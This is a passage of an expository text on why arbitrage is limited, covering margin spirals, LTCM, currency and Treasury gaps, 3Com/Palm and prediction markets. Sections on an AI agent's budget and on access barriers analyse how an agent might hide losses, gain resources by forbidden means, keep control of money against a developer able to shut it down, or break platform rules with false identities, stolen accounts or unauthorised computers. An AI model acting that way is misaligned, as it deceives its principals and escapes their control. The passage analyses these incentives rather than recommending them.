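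An investor who already knew the manager was skilled would stay, and might add money. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect withdrawals to hurt new funds more than funds with long records. They doubt that better contracts would solve the problem. A skilled manager could offer to cover part of any further loss, but may not have the money to do so. Unskilled managers could also make similar offers and hope for luck. Some funds bar withdrawals for one to three years, but investors then risk being stuck with a bad manager.

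Franzoni recounts that in the late 1990s, Soros's hedge fund bought technology shares as they rose and attracted new money. Another hedge fund, Tiger, refused to hold them and fell behind, and its investors withdrew money. Tiger closed in March 2000, just as the shares began to collapse.

Broader evidence also suggests that withdrawals move prices. Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford studied shares that mutual funds sold heavily because investors were leaving the funds. According to Gromb and Vayanos's summary, those shares fell 7.9 percent over two quarters, after adjustment for normal returns, and then gained 6.1 percent over the following year. The recovery suggests that the funds sold because they needed cash, not because they had bad news about the companies.

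Franzoni, Itzhak Ben-David and Rabih Moussawi found that hedge funds cut their holdings of American shares by 12 percent in the worst quarters of 2007 and by 31 percent in those of 2008. Investor withdrawals explained 43 percent of the unusual selling, and withdrawals and borrowing together explained 78 percent. The last two figures come from statistical associations, and some investors may have left funds that would have sold anyway. Mutual funds, which had smaller withdrawals and did not borrow heavily, barely sold.

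### Lenders and margins

Lenders can often force a sale before investors have time to withdraw. Suppose a trader with $100 borrows $900 to buy $1,000 of an underpriced asset, and the lender requires a margin of 10 percent. If the price falls by 2 percent, the position is worth $980 and the trader has $80 left after the debt. That supports a position of only $800, so the trader must sell $180 of the asset. If the lender also raises the margin to 20 percent, the trader can hold only $400 and must sell $580.

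Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2008), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, model two spirals that strengthen each other. In a loss spiral, losses force traders to sell, which pushes the price down and causes more losses. In a margin spiral, price swings lead lenders to demand more collateral, which forces traders to sell and makes prices swing further.

It is not obvious why a lender should demand more security when an asset has become cheaper relative to its value. A lender who knew the asset's value, and knew that the price would soon return to it, would ask for less, because the expected recovery protects the loan. But a lender who sees only prices can't tell a forced sale from bad news, and may conclude from a large fall that the asset has become riskier. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, the lender's rule is approximately

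margin = 2.33 × (10 + 0.3 × size of the last price change)

The factor 2.33 sets the margin high enough to cover all but the worst 1 percent of price moves. Traders with capital of 900 can finance 38 units if the price has not moved, but only 24 after it falls by 20, even before any losses reduce their capital.

The asset in this example is worth 120, but its price can settle at either 120 or about 94. Margins at 120 are low enough for traders to buy everything customers want to sell, whereas a fall to 94 raises margins so much that traders can't buy enough to bring the price back. If the traders lose 150 in an unrelated business, the price can only settle well below 120. A fairly small loss can therefore make the price collapse suddenly, even though the asset's value has not changed.

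Margins rose in several crises. When share prices crashed in October 1987, the margin on a stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader who had committed all their capital at the old margin would have had to close two-thirds of their contracts, even with no losses.

The model also explains why gaps in unrelated assets can widen together. Traders put each dollar of capital where it earns the most, so all the assets they trade end up offering the same profit per dollar of margin:

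gap = margin × profit on an extra dollar of capital

If an extra dollar of capital earns 10 cents, an asset with a $20 margin has a gap of $2, and one with a $50 margin has a gap of $5. A loss in any market makes capital scarcer, which raises the profit on an extra dollar and widens every gap that these traders trade to close.

### Why new money arrives late

Losses and margin calls would matter less if other traders immediately arrived with new money. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that this happens in a crisis, because arbitrageurs specialise and few have the reputation to raise money for trades in an unfamiliar market. *Asset Price Dynamics with Slow-Moving Capital* (Duffie, 2010) describes several markets in which the money arrived late.

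When a company leaves the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, funds that track the index have to sell its shares. In data from the 1990s, the shares fell about 8 percent on the day of the announcement and another 6 percent before the company left. They recovered the whole loss within 60 days of the departure.

Money moves more slowly into insurance against natural disasters. After large claims, such as those for Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers have less capital and charge much higher premiums, which take many months to come down. Premiums also rise for aviation and marine insurance that depends on the same pool of capital, so fear of more hurricanes can't be the main reason for the increase.

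Duffie shows how inattention alone could produce such a pattern. In one version of the model, 20 percent of investors always watch the market and the other 80 percent look only once every 32 periods. On any given date, one thirty-second of the infrequent group is also watching, so 22.5 percent of investors are available to absorb a surprise sale. They accept the extra risk only at a low price, which recovers as other investors return to the market.

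Inattention doesn't fully explain the wide price gaps during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, because dealers at large banks could see them in their own markets. For example, a corporate bond insured against default with a credit default swap should earn about the same as a safe government bond, but during the crisis it earned much more. Duffie thinks banks may have been reluctant to raise new capital because much of the benefit would have gone to their existing creditors, whose loans would have become safer. The gap shrank substantially only after governments forced the banks to take new capital.

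### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) ran into this kind of trouble despite its skill and reputation. John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994, and its team included two Nobel laureates. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of similar securities would converge. *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* (Fleming and Liu, 2013) reports that the fund gained 20 percent in its first year, more than 40 percent in each of the next two, and 17 percent in 1997. The trades earned little per dollar invested, so the fund borrowed heavily to produce these returns.

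*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors at the end of 1997, leaving $4.8 billion of capital to support positions about as large as before. By July 31, 1998, that capital had fallen to $4.1 billion. On August 17 Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on some of its debt, and investors around the world moved their money into safe assets they could easily sell. Almost all the gaps LTCM had bet on then widened.

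The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, or 44 percent of its remaining capital, and ended the month with $2.3 billion. The loss was less than 1.5 percent of the fund's assets, which exceeded $125 billion. LTCM then needed another $1.5 billion, according to the Mail & Guardian, which quotes LTCM executive Eric Rosenfeld as saying, "We dreamed of the day when we'd have opportunities like this." But the fund could not raise the money.

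In September the firms on the other side of LTCM's trades demanded as much collateral as they could get, and the fund's positions were too large to shrink quickly. On September 23, fourteen banks and brokerage firms that were among those with the most to lose if the fund failed agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of it. Fleming and Liu report that the rescued fund sold most of its remaining positions in an orderly way and repaid the $3.6 billion by the end of 1999.

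LTCM's collapse fits the margin spiral better than it fits Shleifer and Vishny's account of investors who leave. LTCM had chosen to return money to its investors, while its lenders pressed it for more collateral. If it had kept the $2.7 billion it returned, and its positions and losses had been the same, it would have had $5 billion at the end of August instead of $2.3 billion.

Mistaken beliefs also contributed. The Working Group found that LTCM's models had underestimated the risks and the effect of the fund's own trades on prices. The fund's lenders also did not understand its risks while they were lending on easy terms. They trusted the fund enough to let it borrow too much, then made it difficult for the fund to recover once they lost that trust.

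### A gap between currencies

LTCM's trades were obviously risky, but a simpler currency trade has appeared profitable most of the time since 2008. Under covered interest parity, lending dollars should earn the same as converting them into another currency, lending that currency, and agreeing today on the exchange rate for converting back.

Suppose one-year interest rates are 4 percent in dollars and 1 percent in yen, and a dollar buys 100 yen. A bank borrows $100, changes it into 10,000 yen, and lends the yen for a year to end up with 10,100 yen. It also signs a forward contract, which fixes the exchange rate at which it will sell those yen for dollars at year's end. If that rate is 97.12 yen per dollar, the bank receives $104, just enough to repay its loan. If the rate is 96.88, it receives $104.25 and keeps 25 cents.

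Before the financial crisis, this profit was usually close to zero for major currencies. In a 2018 study, Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan found that the gap averaged about a quarter of a percentage point a year between 2010 and 2016, close to the 25 cents in this example. Neither trading costs nor the risk of default could explain it.

The customers on the other side of the trade are often investors and borrowers outside the United States who need dollars. They can borrow their own currency and swap it into dollars, which the Dallas Fed calls synthetic dollar borrowing. *The Implications of CIP Deviations for International Capital Flows* (Kubitza, Sigaux and Vandeweyer, 2026) finds that euro-area investors other than banks hedge nearly half of their dollar holdings in a similar way. They mostly use short-term contracts that they must renew long before their bonds mature.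 When the gap widens, renewing costs more and the investors cut their dollar bond holdings. They can be willing to pay for hedging without misjudging value, so the gap can exist without noise traders.

Banks could supply more dollars, but the trade enlarges their balance sheets. A leverage ratio requires a bank to have a minimum amount of equity for each dollar of assets, however safe those assets are. Suppose the minimum is 5 percent and the ratio limits how much the bank can do. A trade that adds $100 of assets then requires $5 more equity. If shareholders expect that equity to earn 10 percentage points more than the bank pays on its debt, the trade has to earn an extra 50 cents to be worthwhile, so a riskless profit of 25 cents is too small.

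The timing of changes in the gap is good evidence that these rules matter. Some banks outside the United States report their leverage ratios only for the last day of each quarter, so they have a reason to shrink their balance sheets for that day. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan found that the gap on a one-week contract jumps when the contract spans the end of a quarter. An International Monetary Fund analysis, reported in Risk.net's *Post-crisis rules roil US cross-currency basis*, also links these jumps to the European leverage ratio. Doubts about whether a borrower will repay would be unlikely to follow this schedule.

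The gap persists. Borner and Sorg (2026), in *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, measured it daily between the dollar and the Swiss franc for contracts of many different lengths. They found a slow-moving component, along with sharp swings in short contracts around quarter-ends. The gap is harder to measure in emerging markets because local interest rates may include compensation for default risk. Dao and Gourinchas (2025), in *Covered Interest Parity in Emerging Markets*, therefore compared bonds that international institutions had issued in dollars and in eight local currencies. They found that the gaps still moved with the supply of and demand for forward contracts.

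### Treasury trades and the new leverage rule

Leverage ratios also discourage low-risk trades in US government bonds (Treasuries). One such trade uses an interest rate swap, a contract in which one party pays a fixed rate and receives a short-term rate that changes over time. A trader could borrow at short-term rates to buy a 30-year Treasury that yields 4.5 percent, and use a swap to pay a fixed 4 percent. If the short-term rate from the swap covers the cost of borrowing, the trader keeps half a percentage point a year.

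Thirty-year swap rates have been below the yields on 30-year Treasuries for most of the time since late 2008. Trading on this gap carries risk, because the trader has to keep renewing the loan for up to 30 years and post more collateral if the gap widens. The trade also takes up a lot of space on a bank's balance sheet for a small profit.

American regulators eased their leverage rule in November 2025. Their final rule, *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), explains that the largest bank groups previously needed equity of 3 percent of their total exposure, plus a buffer of more than 2 percent to avoid limits on dividends and some bonuses. A ratio this strict could discourage them from trading Treasuries, because a leverage ratio requires as much equity for a safe asset as for a riskier one.

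Each group's new buffer is half of the surcharge that the group already faces for its importance to the financial system. The buffer for the banks within these groups can't exceed 1 percent, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025). The rule took effect on April 1, 2026, although banks could adopt it from January.

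For a group with a surcharge of 2 percent, the requirement falls from 5 percent to 4. In the currency example, the profit needed to justify $100 of extra assets falls from 50 cents to 40, which is still more than the 25 cents available. Regulators also considered leaving some Treasuries out of the calculation but decided against it, according to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*. The change should therefore narrow some gaps without closing them, and it does not stop European banks from shrinking their balance sheets at the end of a quarter.

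### An AI agent's budget

An AI agent that works with someone else's money is in much the same position as Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs. Its principal, the person or company it works for, supplies money, computing power and access, and can take them back. If the agent reports a loss halfway through a project, the principal may attribute the loss to bad luck, poor judgment or the agent pursuing some aim of its own. Greater ability protects the agent from losing these resources only if the principal can recognise it.

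Copies of an AI model have roughly the same skill, so a principal can judge each one by the record of thousands and learns little from a single loss. But if the principal traces the loss to a flaw in the model, every copy may lose its budget at once. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs likewise gain or lose investors together, because they all follow the same strategy.

This friction restrains agents that seem to be failing, which may not be the ones a principal should worry about. In the three-period example, arbitrageurs whose trade succeeds in period 2 end up with 0.227, slightly more than the 0.222 the trade produced, because investors reward good results with more money. An agent that gained resources by means its principal would forbid could likewise receive a larger budget if the principal saw only the results. An agent that expects to lose its budget after a loss also has a reason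 to hide the loss. Funds limit this problem by regularly valuing their positions at market prices, but many projects an agent might work on have no market price.

An agent with its own money and no debts would not face withdrawals. It could buy in period 2 at 0.764 and wait for the 31 percent gain. To build up funds, it might keep a share of its trading profits, sell its work, or find investors who accept a long ban on withdrawals. Trading profits alone would usually accumulate slowly, since $10,000 growing at 20 percent a year takes about 25 years to reach $1 million. Selling work could be much faster because the income grows with the number of copies of the agent. A thousand copies that each earned $100 a day after paying for computing power would make $36.5 million in a year, if they could find that much work.

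The agent would also have to keep control of the money. A company that holds the account can close it, and a developer that can shut down every copy of the agent can stop it from spending anything. This friction depends on whether anyone can take the money back or cut the agent off from it, which legal ownership only partly determines.

Even an agent with secure funds would face margin calls if it borrowed to make larger trades. When this happened to LTCM, its partners lost heavily on their own stakes in the fund. Traders who use only their own capital may also pull back after losses. Franzoni cites evidence that specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, who traded with their own capital, did less to absorb other people's orders after losing money. People tend to take less risk when they become poorer, but an agent that cared only about its average profit might not.

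An agent that watched markets constantly and had cash on hand could reach a gap sooner than Duffie's inattentive investors. With $1 billion of its own, it could also make the currency trade without borrowing, and at the rates in the example it would earn $2.5 million a year more than by lending its dollars directly. But it would still need a counterparty for the forward contract, usually a bank, and the contract would take up space on the bank's balance sheet whoever the customer was.

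## Gains that are visible but cannot be collected

Skill, patience and secure funds do not help a trader who cannot open the position. In March 2000, journalists were explaining a huge price gap between two American technology companies, but professional investors who wanted to exploit it struggled to borrow the shares they needed.

### 3Com and Palm

3Com sold computer networking equipment and owned Palm, which made handheld computers. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, so a buyer of one 3Com share would get about 1.525 Palm shares, along with a claim on everything else 3Com owned. That claim could not be worth less than zero, so a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

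*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) reports that Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $145 for 3Com. But 3Com closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. The shortfall of $63 a share valued the rest of 3Com at minus $22 billion, although the company was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. That implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

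To exploit the gap, a trader would buy one 3Com share, sell 1.525 Palm shares short, and repay the lender with the Palm shares that 3Com later handed out. Lamont and Thaler found 18 companies that announced plans like 3Com's between 1996 and 2000, and six of them clearly had a negative implied value at some point. The same kind of trade would have made money in all six cases if borrowing the shares had been free and easy.

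To borrow shares, a short seller has to find an owner who will lend them, and then leave the proceeds of the sale with that lender as security. The lender pays less than the market rate of interest on this cash and keeps the difference as a fee. When the shares are very scarce, the interest rate falls below zero, so the short seller pays the lender.

Very few Palm shares were available to borrow. 3Com still held 95 percent of Palm's shares and could not legally lend them because it had not registered them for public sale. Individuals owned much of the rest, and brokers rarely lend shares from small accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that the brokers and institutions with most of the available stock had generally agreed not to lend it immediately. By the first official count in March, traders had sold short 19 percent of the publicly traded shares. The figure reached 45 percent a month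 later and 148 percent in July. It can exceed 100 percent because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again. The price gap shrank as more borrowed shares came onto the market.

One study put the borrowing fee at 35 percent a year in July. At that rate, borrowing 1.525 Palm shares for nine months from the first day would have cost about $38, so the fee explains only part of the $63 gap. Many traders could not find shares to borrow, and those who did faced the risk that the lender would ask for them back. Franzoni notes that such recalls affected about 15 percent of positions in the 82 cases that Mitchell and colleagues studied.

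### The same cost in option prices

Options let traders bet against Palm without borrowing its shares. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call option gives the right to buy one. A trader who buys a put and sells a call, both at $55 and expiring in November, has in effect agreed to sell a share for $55 that month.

In mid-March, when Palm's share price had fallen to $55.25, the put cost $23.63 and selling the call brought in $10. The trader could also borrow $52.75 against the $55 due in November. Together these left the trader with $39.12 in cash, 29 percent less than the price of a share. With options expiring in May, the same trade brought in only 14 percent less than the share price. The discount was larger for the later expiry, as one would expect if it reflected the cost of borrowing shares.

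Lamont and Thaler then used option prices to value the Palm shares inside 3Com. The implied value of the rest of 3Com rose from minus $16.26 a share to $1.56, which left almost nothing for an arbitrageur to gain. In the few weeks when option prices did leave a profit, Lamont personally traded on it, but he and Thaler suspect an order of a few million dollars would have moved those prices enough to remove the opportunity.

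Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that these prices were not a mistake. Owners of publicly traded Palm shares could earn large fees by lending them, while 3Com earned nothing on the Palm shares it held, so the two kinds of share had different values. Option prices support this account. Until May 8, they implied a lending fee of about 28 percent a year for August to November. 3Com then announced that it would distribute its Palm shares in July, which would end the scarcity, and the implied fee for those months fell to about zero.

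Lending fees do not explain everyone's behaviour, because someone has to own each share without lending it. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that these owners doubted that the distribution would happen, or thought little of 3Com's other business. But in mid-March, investors could have used options to lock in a Palm share for November, whatever 3Com decided, at a cost equivalent to paying $42.62 immediately. Those who paid $55.25 and never lent their shares probably overpaid. Both papers still agree that the gap offered arbitrageurs no easy profit.

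### How costs create a band

Traders cannot profit from a price gap smaller than the cost of trading on it. Gromb and Vayanos describe models by Tuckman and Vila in which arbitrageurs act only when a gap is large enough to cover the cost of holding the position. The gap can therefore vary within a band without arbitrageurs acting to close it. Fama's later definition of an efficient market allows for such a band.

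Cherkes and colleagues describe a dealer who, in April 2012, was asking $8,985.70 for a bag of 2,000 half-dollar coins that contained $9,015.20 worth of silver. Refining the coins would have cost $400 to $600, so the price could have fallen by several hundred dollars before anyone profited from melting them.

Prediction markets make the band easy to calculate. They sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens (YES) or if it doesn't (NO). A trader who buys YES on one platform and NO on another will receive $1 either way, provided both contracts describe the same event. The profit is

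profit = 1 − price of YES − price of NO − trading costs on both platforms

Suppose YES costs 52 cents, NO costs 44 cents, and trading costs are 1 cent on each platform. The trader pays 98 cents and gains 2. If the platforms pay out in a month, this is an excellent return. If they pay out in a year, and the money could have earned 4 percent elsewhere, waiting costs almost 4 cents and the trade isn't worth making.

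The cost of waiting is visible in contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) cite a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded at around 96 cents for months. Buyers could expect to earn about 4 percent for locking up their money for most of a year. They estimate that money locked in many such near-certain contracts earned an average of 3 to 7 percent a year, depending on which prices they used. These estimates may be somewhat high, since traders may still have had slight doubts about the outcomes.

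Costs and waiting do not explain every price gap between platforms. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that even heavily traded pairs of contracts typically differed in price by 2 to 4 percent after trading costs. Fees on one platform, Futuur, were often at least as large as the gap. But before the 2024 American presidential election, the gap between the two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, averaged about 3 cents after costs. Regulation contributed to this gap by partly separating the two platforms' customers. A simulated trader who repeatedly took the best available pair and waited for the payout earned more than 1,200 percent in 800 days. The simulation allowed for fees and typical differences between buying and selling prices, but a large trader would also have moved the prices.

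This price impact limits how much anyone can earn from a gap. Suppose a gap is 5 cents per contract, trading costs are 2 cents, and every 1,000 contracts a trader buys narrow the gap by 1 cent. The trader should stop after 3,000 contracts, when the remaining gap just covers the costs. The average profit is 1.5 cents per contract, or $45 in total, and having more money to trade with would not increase it.

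### Gains on paper and gains in hand

With some Polymarket contracts, traders can collect one kind of gain immediately but have to wait for another. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. A NO contract on A and a NO contract on B together pay $1 if A or B wins, and $2 if C wins. A dollar in cash plus a YES contract on C is worth the same in each case.

Polymarket's NegRisk Adapter program immediately exchanges the two NO contracts for a dollar and a YES contract on C. If the two NO contracts cost $1.50 and YES on C sells for 53 cents, a trader can buy, convert and sell to make 3 cents before fees. If YES on C costs 47 cents and the two NO contracts sell for $1.50, the prices are again inconsistent by 3 cents, but the program can't convert a dollar and a YES contract into two NO contracts. The trader can instead buy YES on all three candidates for 97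 cents and wait for the election result.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, reconstructed the orders on offer during a sample of hours in April and May 2026. After fees, they found 2,098 episodes of inconsistent prices in the direction that traders cannot convert, and only 36 in the direction they can. In earlier trading records, they found about $1.12 million in profits. Traders who used the adapter made 97 percent of this, while those who bought complete sets of contracts and waited made only about $32,000.

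These results fit the idea that immediate conversion keeps prices consistent, but they do not prove it. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no adapter, inconsistencies were about equally common in both directions. This also fits the idea, although the earlier markets differed in other ways too. The evidence on how long inconsistencies last is weak, because the sample contained only five episodes with a known duration in the convertible direction.

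Many of the 2,098 episodes may not have been missed gains. A complete set of YES contracts that will pay $1 in six months is worth only about 98 cents today to someone who can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. Where traders can collect immediately, they seem to have left little profit untaken. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, probably in part because more traders were competing.

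Gebele and colleagues wrote a working prototype of the missing conversion. In a market with five outcomes, it needs only about 10 percent more computation than the existing program, but traders can't use it unless Polymarket adopts it.

### Which barriers greater ability removes

An access barrier restrains an AI agent only if the agent cannot get around it. Greater ability helps with a physical or technical barrier when the barrier is a cost that better methods can reduce. In the silver example, an agent that could refine a bag of coins for $20 would have made a profit. Ability does not help when supply is fixed, as with the Palm shares available to borrow in the first days of trading. Other traders had already thought of using options as a substitute, and option prices included much the same cost.

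Other barriers are rules that someone enforces. Securities law prevented 3Com from lending its Palm shares, Polymarket decides which conversions its program will make, and an exchange can refuse to open an account for anyone who fails an identity check. Greater ability does not remove such a rule, but it might help an agent persuade someone to change it, or find an eligible person to trade for it. It could also help the agent break the rule with a false identity, a stolen account or a flaw in the platform's software.

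A trader who breaks a rule risks losing money even before any legal penalty. A platform that holds the trader's money until the payout can refuse to return it if the trader is found to have used a false identity. An agent that stakes 98 cents to gain 2 would lose money on average if the chance of losing its stake were above 2 percent. This deterrent is much weaker if the agent has nothing at stake, as when it steals money from someone else's account. The models of arbitrage are of little help in such cases because they generally assume that traders obey the rules.

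An agent faces price impact no matter how able or rich it is. It may reduce the impact by trading slowly, which gives new orders time to arrive. Using a thousand copies would not increase the $45 available in the earlier example, because all the copies would be buying the same contracts. But price impact limits only the profit from each gap, and an agent can look for many gaps. A profit of 8 cents is hardly worth a person's time, but an agent that could find and make each trade for a cent would keep trading as long as new gaps appeared. Price impact also restrains only agents that buy and sell, so an agent that gained unauthorised access to idle computers would not drive up their price by using them.

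## The cost of finding a gap and getting there first

Before traders can exploit a gap they have to find it, which means collecting data, reading contracts and paying for analysis. If someone else exploits the gap first, that work earns nothing. A trader who never finds the gap takes none of the gain, whereas one who finds it but fears it will widen still takes part.

### Why some gap has to remain

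Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all information if information costs money. If they did, anyone could learn what an asset was worth by looking at its price, so nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices would reflect none of that information, and this couldn't last either, because a trader who paid for some research could make an easy profit.

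In their model, research can reveal part of an asset's future payoff, and the rest is unforeseeable. Each trader decides whether to pay a cost, c, for the research. Traders who don't pay try to infer the answer from the price, but random changes in the supply of the asset blur it. More traders pay until the advantage of being informed is worth exactly what it costs. At that point

share hidden = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

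where the share hidden is the fraction of the learnable uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the price. The traders' aversion to risk is a, and n is the variance that research can remove divided by the variance that it can't.

If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out 10.5 percent of what research could reveal. Halving the cost of information reduces this to 5.1 percent, and cutting it to a tenth reduces this to 1 percent. As long as some traders remain uninformed, the share left out falls roughly in proportion to the cost.

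The amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula. Random trading makes prices harder to read, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for research and their trades restore the accuracy of the price. The formula multiplies the cost of research by traders' risk aversion. Traders who are ten times as tolerant of risk take larger positions, which makes the same research worth more to them, so the hidden share falls as much as it would if research cost a tenth as much.

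*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to computation. Anyone can look up past prices, but extracting useful patterns from them takes computing power, and traders differ in how much they can afford. A market may therefore look efficient to a trader with a laptop even though a trader with a data center can find patterns worth trading on.

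### When everyone can read about the gap

Academic journals provide a test of this argument, because a published article gives every trader a discovery almost for free. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 company characteristics that earlier research had found to predict share returns. They compared returns in the years the original research covered with returns in two later periods, one before publication and one after.

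Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1 percent a month in the original study would have earned 0.74 percent before publication and 0.42 percent afterwards. The first drop is roughly an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, because a few traders may have seen drafts and caused part of the drop by trading on them. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who learned from the articles.

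By then, finding the patterns took almost no effort, so the difficulty of searching can't explain why 42 percent of the return survived. McLean and Pontiff found that more of it survived in shares that were hard to trade or had large price swings unrelated to the wider market, which suggests that risk and trading costs held arbitrageurs back. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 such patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Traders everywhere could read the same journals, so easy access to information does not seem to be enough to eliminate the gains.

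### Forty million dollars on Polymarket

Researchers can measure gaps more directly in prediction markets because the rules fix what each contract will pay. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated that traders had taken about $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket from events that ended between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Where the prices disagreed | How traders profited | Approximate profit |
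|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one outcome | Bought both for less than $1, or created a pair for $1 and sold both for more | $10.6 million |
| All the possible outcomes of one event | Mostly bought YES on every outcome, or NO on every outcome | $29.0 million |
| Two markets with linked outcomes | Bought YES contracts that together covered every possibility | $0.1 million |

Buying NO on every outcome works because all but one of the contracts will pay. If an election has three candidates and each NO contract costs 65 cents, the trader pays $1.95 and receives $2.

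Linked markets take more thought. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, a summary of the study, gives an example with two markets, one for the party that will win an election and one for the margin of victory. A contract on a Democratic win costs 48 cents, and contracts on all the possible Republican margins cost 40 cents in total. One of these contracts must pay $1, so a trader who buys them all for 88 cents gains 12 cents.

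Traders probably took risks to earn some of the $40 million. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases within about an hour of each other as parts of one trade, and prices could have moved against the trader between purchases. This may help explain why their total is so much larger than the $1.12 million in the trading records that Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes examined. Ten accounts made about a fifth of the $40 million, and the most successful one made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each. Saguillo and colleagues thought the largest accounts traded so often that they looked like bots.

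The profit from linked markets may be small partly because the links are hard to find. Polymarket had 305 political markets for election day in 2024 alone, which make 46,360 possible pairs. To find the linked pairs, Saguillo and colleagues gave each pair to a language model and asked it to list the combinations of outcomes that could occur. Two unrelated markets with three outcomes each have nine possible combinations, so a shorter list means that the result of one market limits the result of the other.

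The model classified 1,576 pairs as dependent. A separate program reduced these to 374 that seemed to permit arbitrage, and the researchers kept 13 after checking them by hand. The model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college, and the Senate with the House. It also got stuck in loops on some pairs, and more than 4,000 of its answers failed basic consistency checks. It was a small open model from early 2025, so a current one would probably do better. Even in the 13 remaining pairs, most gaps appeared when few people were trading, and the largest possible profit averaged only about $100.

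### Gaps that close in seconds

On busy markets, the simplest gaps have become rare. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the best prices for 173 professional basketball games in February and early March 2026. They found only seven exploitable gaps between the YES and NO prices of the same contract in 75 million snapshots. The median gap lasted 3.6 seconds, but each round of recording took between 3.6 and 5.5 seconds, so the true duration is uncertain. Many shorter gaps may have opened and closed between snapshots.

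Polymarket's software allows few such gaps within a single contract. When someone offers to buy YES at 40 cents, the software also displays an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, which keeps the two prices consistent. It does not link the prices of separate contracts this way, even when one result guarantees another. For example, a team that wins by at least two points must also win the game, but the contracts on these two events trade independently.

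Cheng and colleagues found 290 usable gaps between contracts of this kind, mostly in the last minutes of games. During play, the median gap lasted 16 seconds. To exploit one, a trader could buy a contract that pays $1 if a team wins and another that pays $1 unless it wins by two or more points. At least one must pay, and both pay if the team wins by exactly one point, though no trade in the sample received this double payment. The median return was about 1 percent. In 77 percent of cases few contracts were available, about 15 on average, so a typical profit would have been about 15 cents.

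The study counted only the best price on offer, and a trader could sometimes have bought more at slightly worse prices. Displayed offers can also understate how much other people are willing to trade. Rothschild and Pennock, in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, made more than $3,000 of experimental trades on older exchanges and found substantial demand beyond the published orders. They also found that prices for identical contracts on different exchanges often differed enough for a trader to earn 1 to 5 percent, and that these gaps sometimes lasted for months. Noticing them took no sophisticated analysis, so the effort of finding them can't alone explain why they lasted.

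More traders seem to make gaps smaller. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) cites a study of Polymarket's 2024 presidential market in which gaps shrank as participation grew.

### A search across 255,000 contracts

In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, a much larger study that appeared in October 2026, Shi and Zhai looked for logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts. They found 1.9 million by using the platforms' descriptions of how contracts were grouped and analyzing the wording of the rules.

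Gebele and Matthes give the example of two contracts, one that pays $1 if a Republican wins the 2028 presidential election and another that pays $1 if J.D. Vance wins it. Assuming that Vance would run as a Republican, the pair can pay (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1), but never (0, 1). Prices are consistent if they are a weighted average of these possible payments, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull.

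Suppose the Republican contract costs 45 cents and the Vance contract costs 48. No set of probabilities can produce these prices, because Vance can't be more likely to win than his party. A trader who buys YES on the Republican contract for 45 cents and NO on Vance for 52 spends 97 cents and is sure to receive at least $1. Shi and Zhai prove that an arbitrage exists whenever prices fall outside the convex hull. They used integer programming, a standard method for problems with whole-number or yes-or-no choices, to find the best combination of contracts to buy.

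They then simulated an arbitrageur trading against real past orders on Polymarket. It earned a riskless 3.5 percent a week after fees and the difference between buying and selling prices, enough to grow money sixfold in a year if reinvested.

No real trader could count on such a return. The simulated arbitrageur takes every displayed order for every opportunity, as though it had no rivals who might take the second contract after it had bought the first. Recorded orders also can't react, whereas real traders who kept losing money to an arbitrageur would probably change their prices or stop trading. The 3.5 percent covers only portfolios whose contracts had already settled, which leaves out money still tied up in others. A real trader would also have to pay for the search. A high percentage return may apply to only a small amount of money, as it did in the basketball markets.

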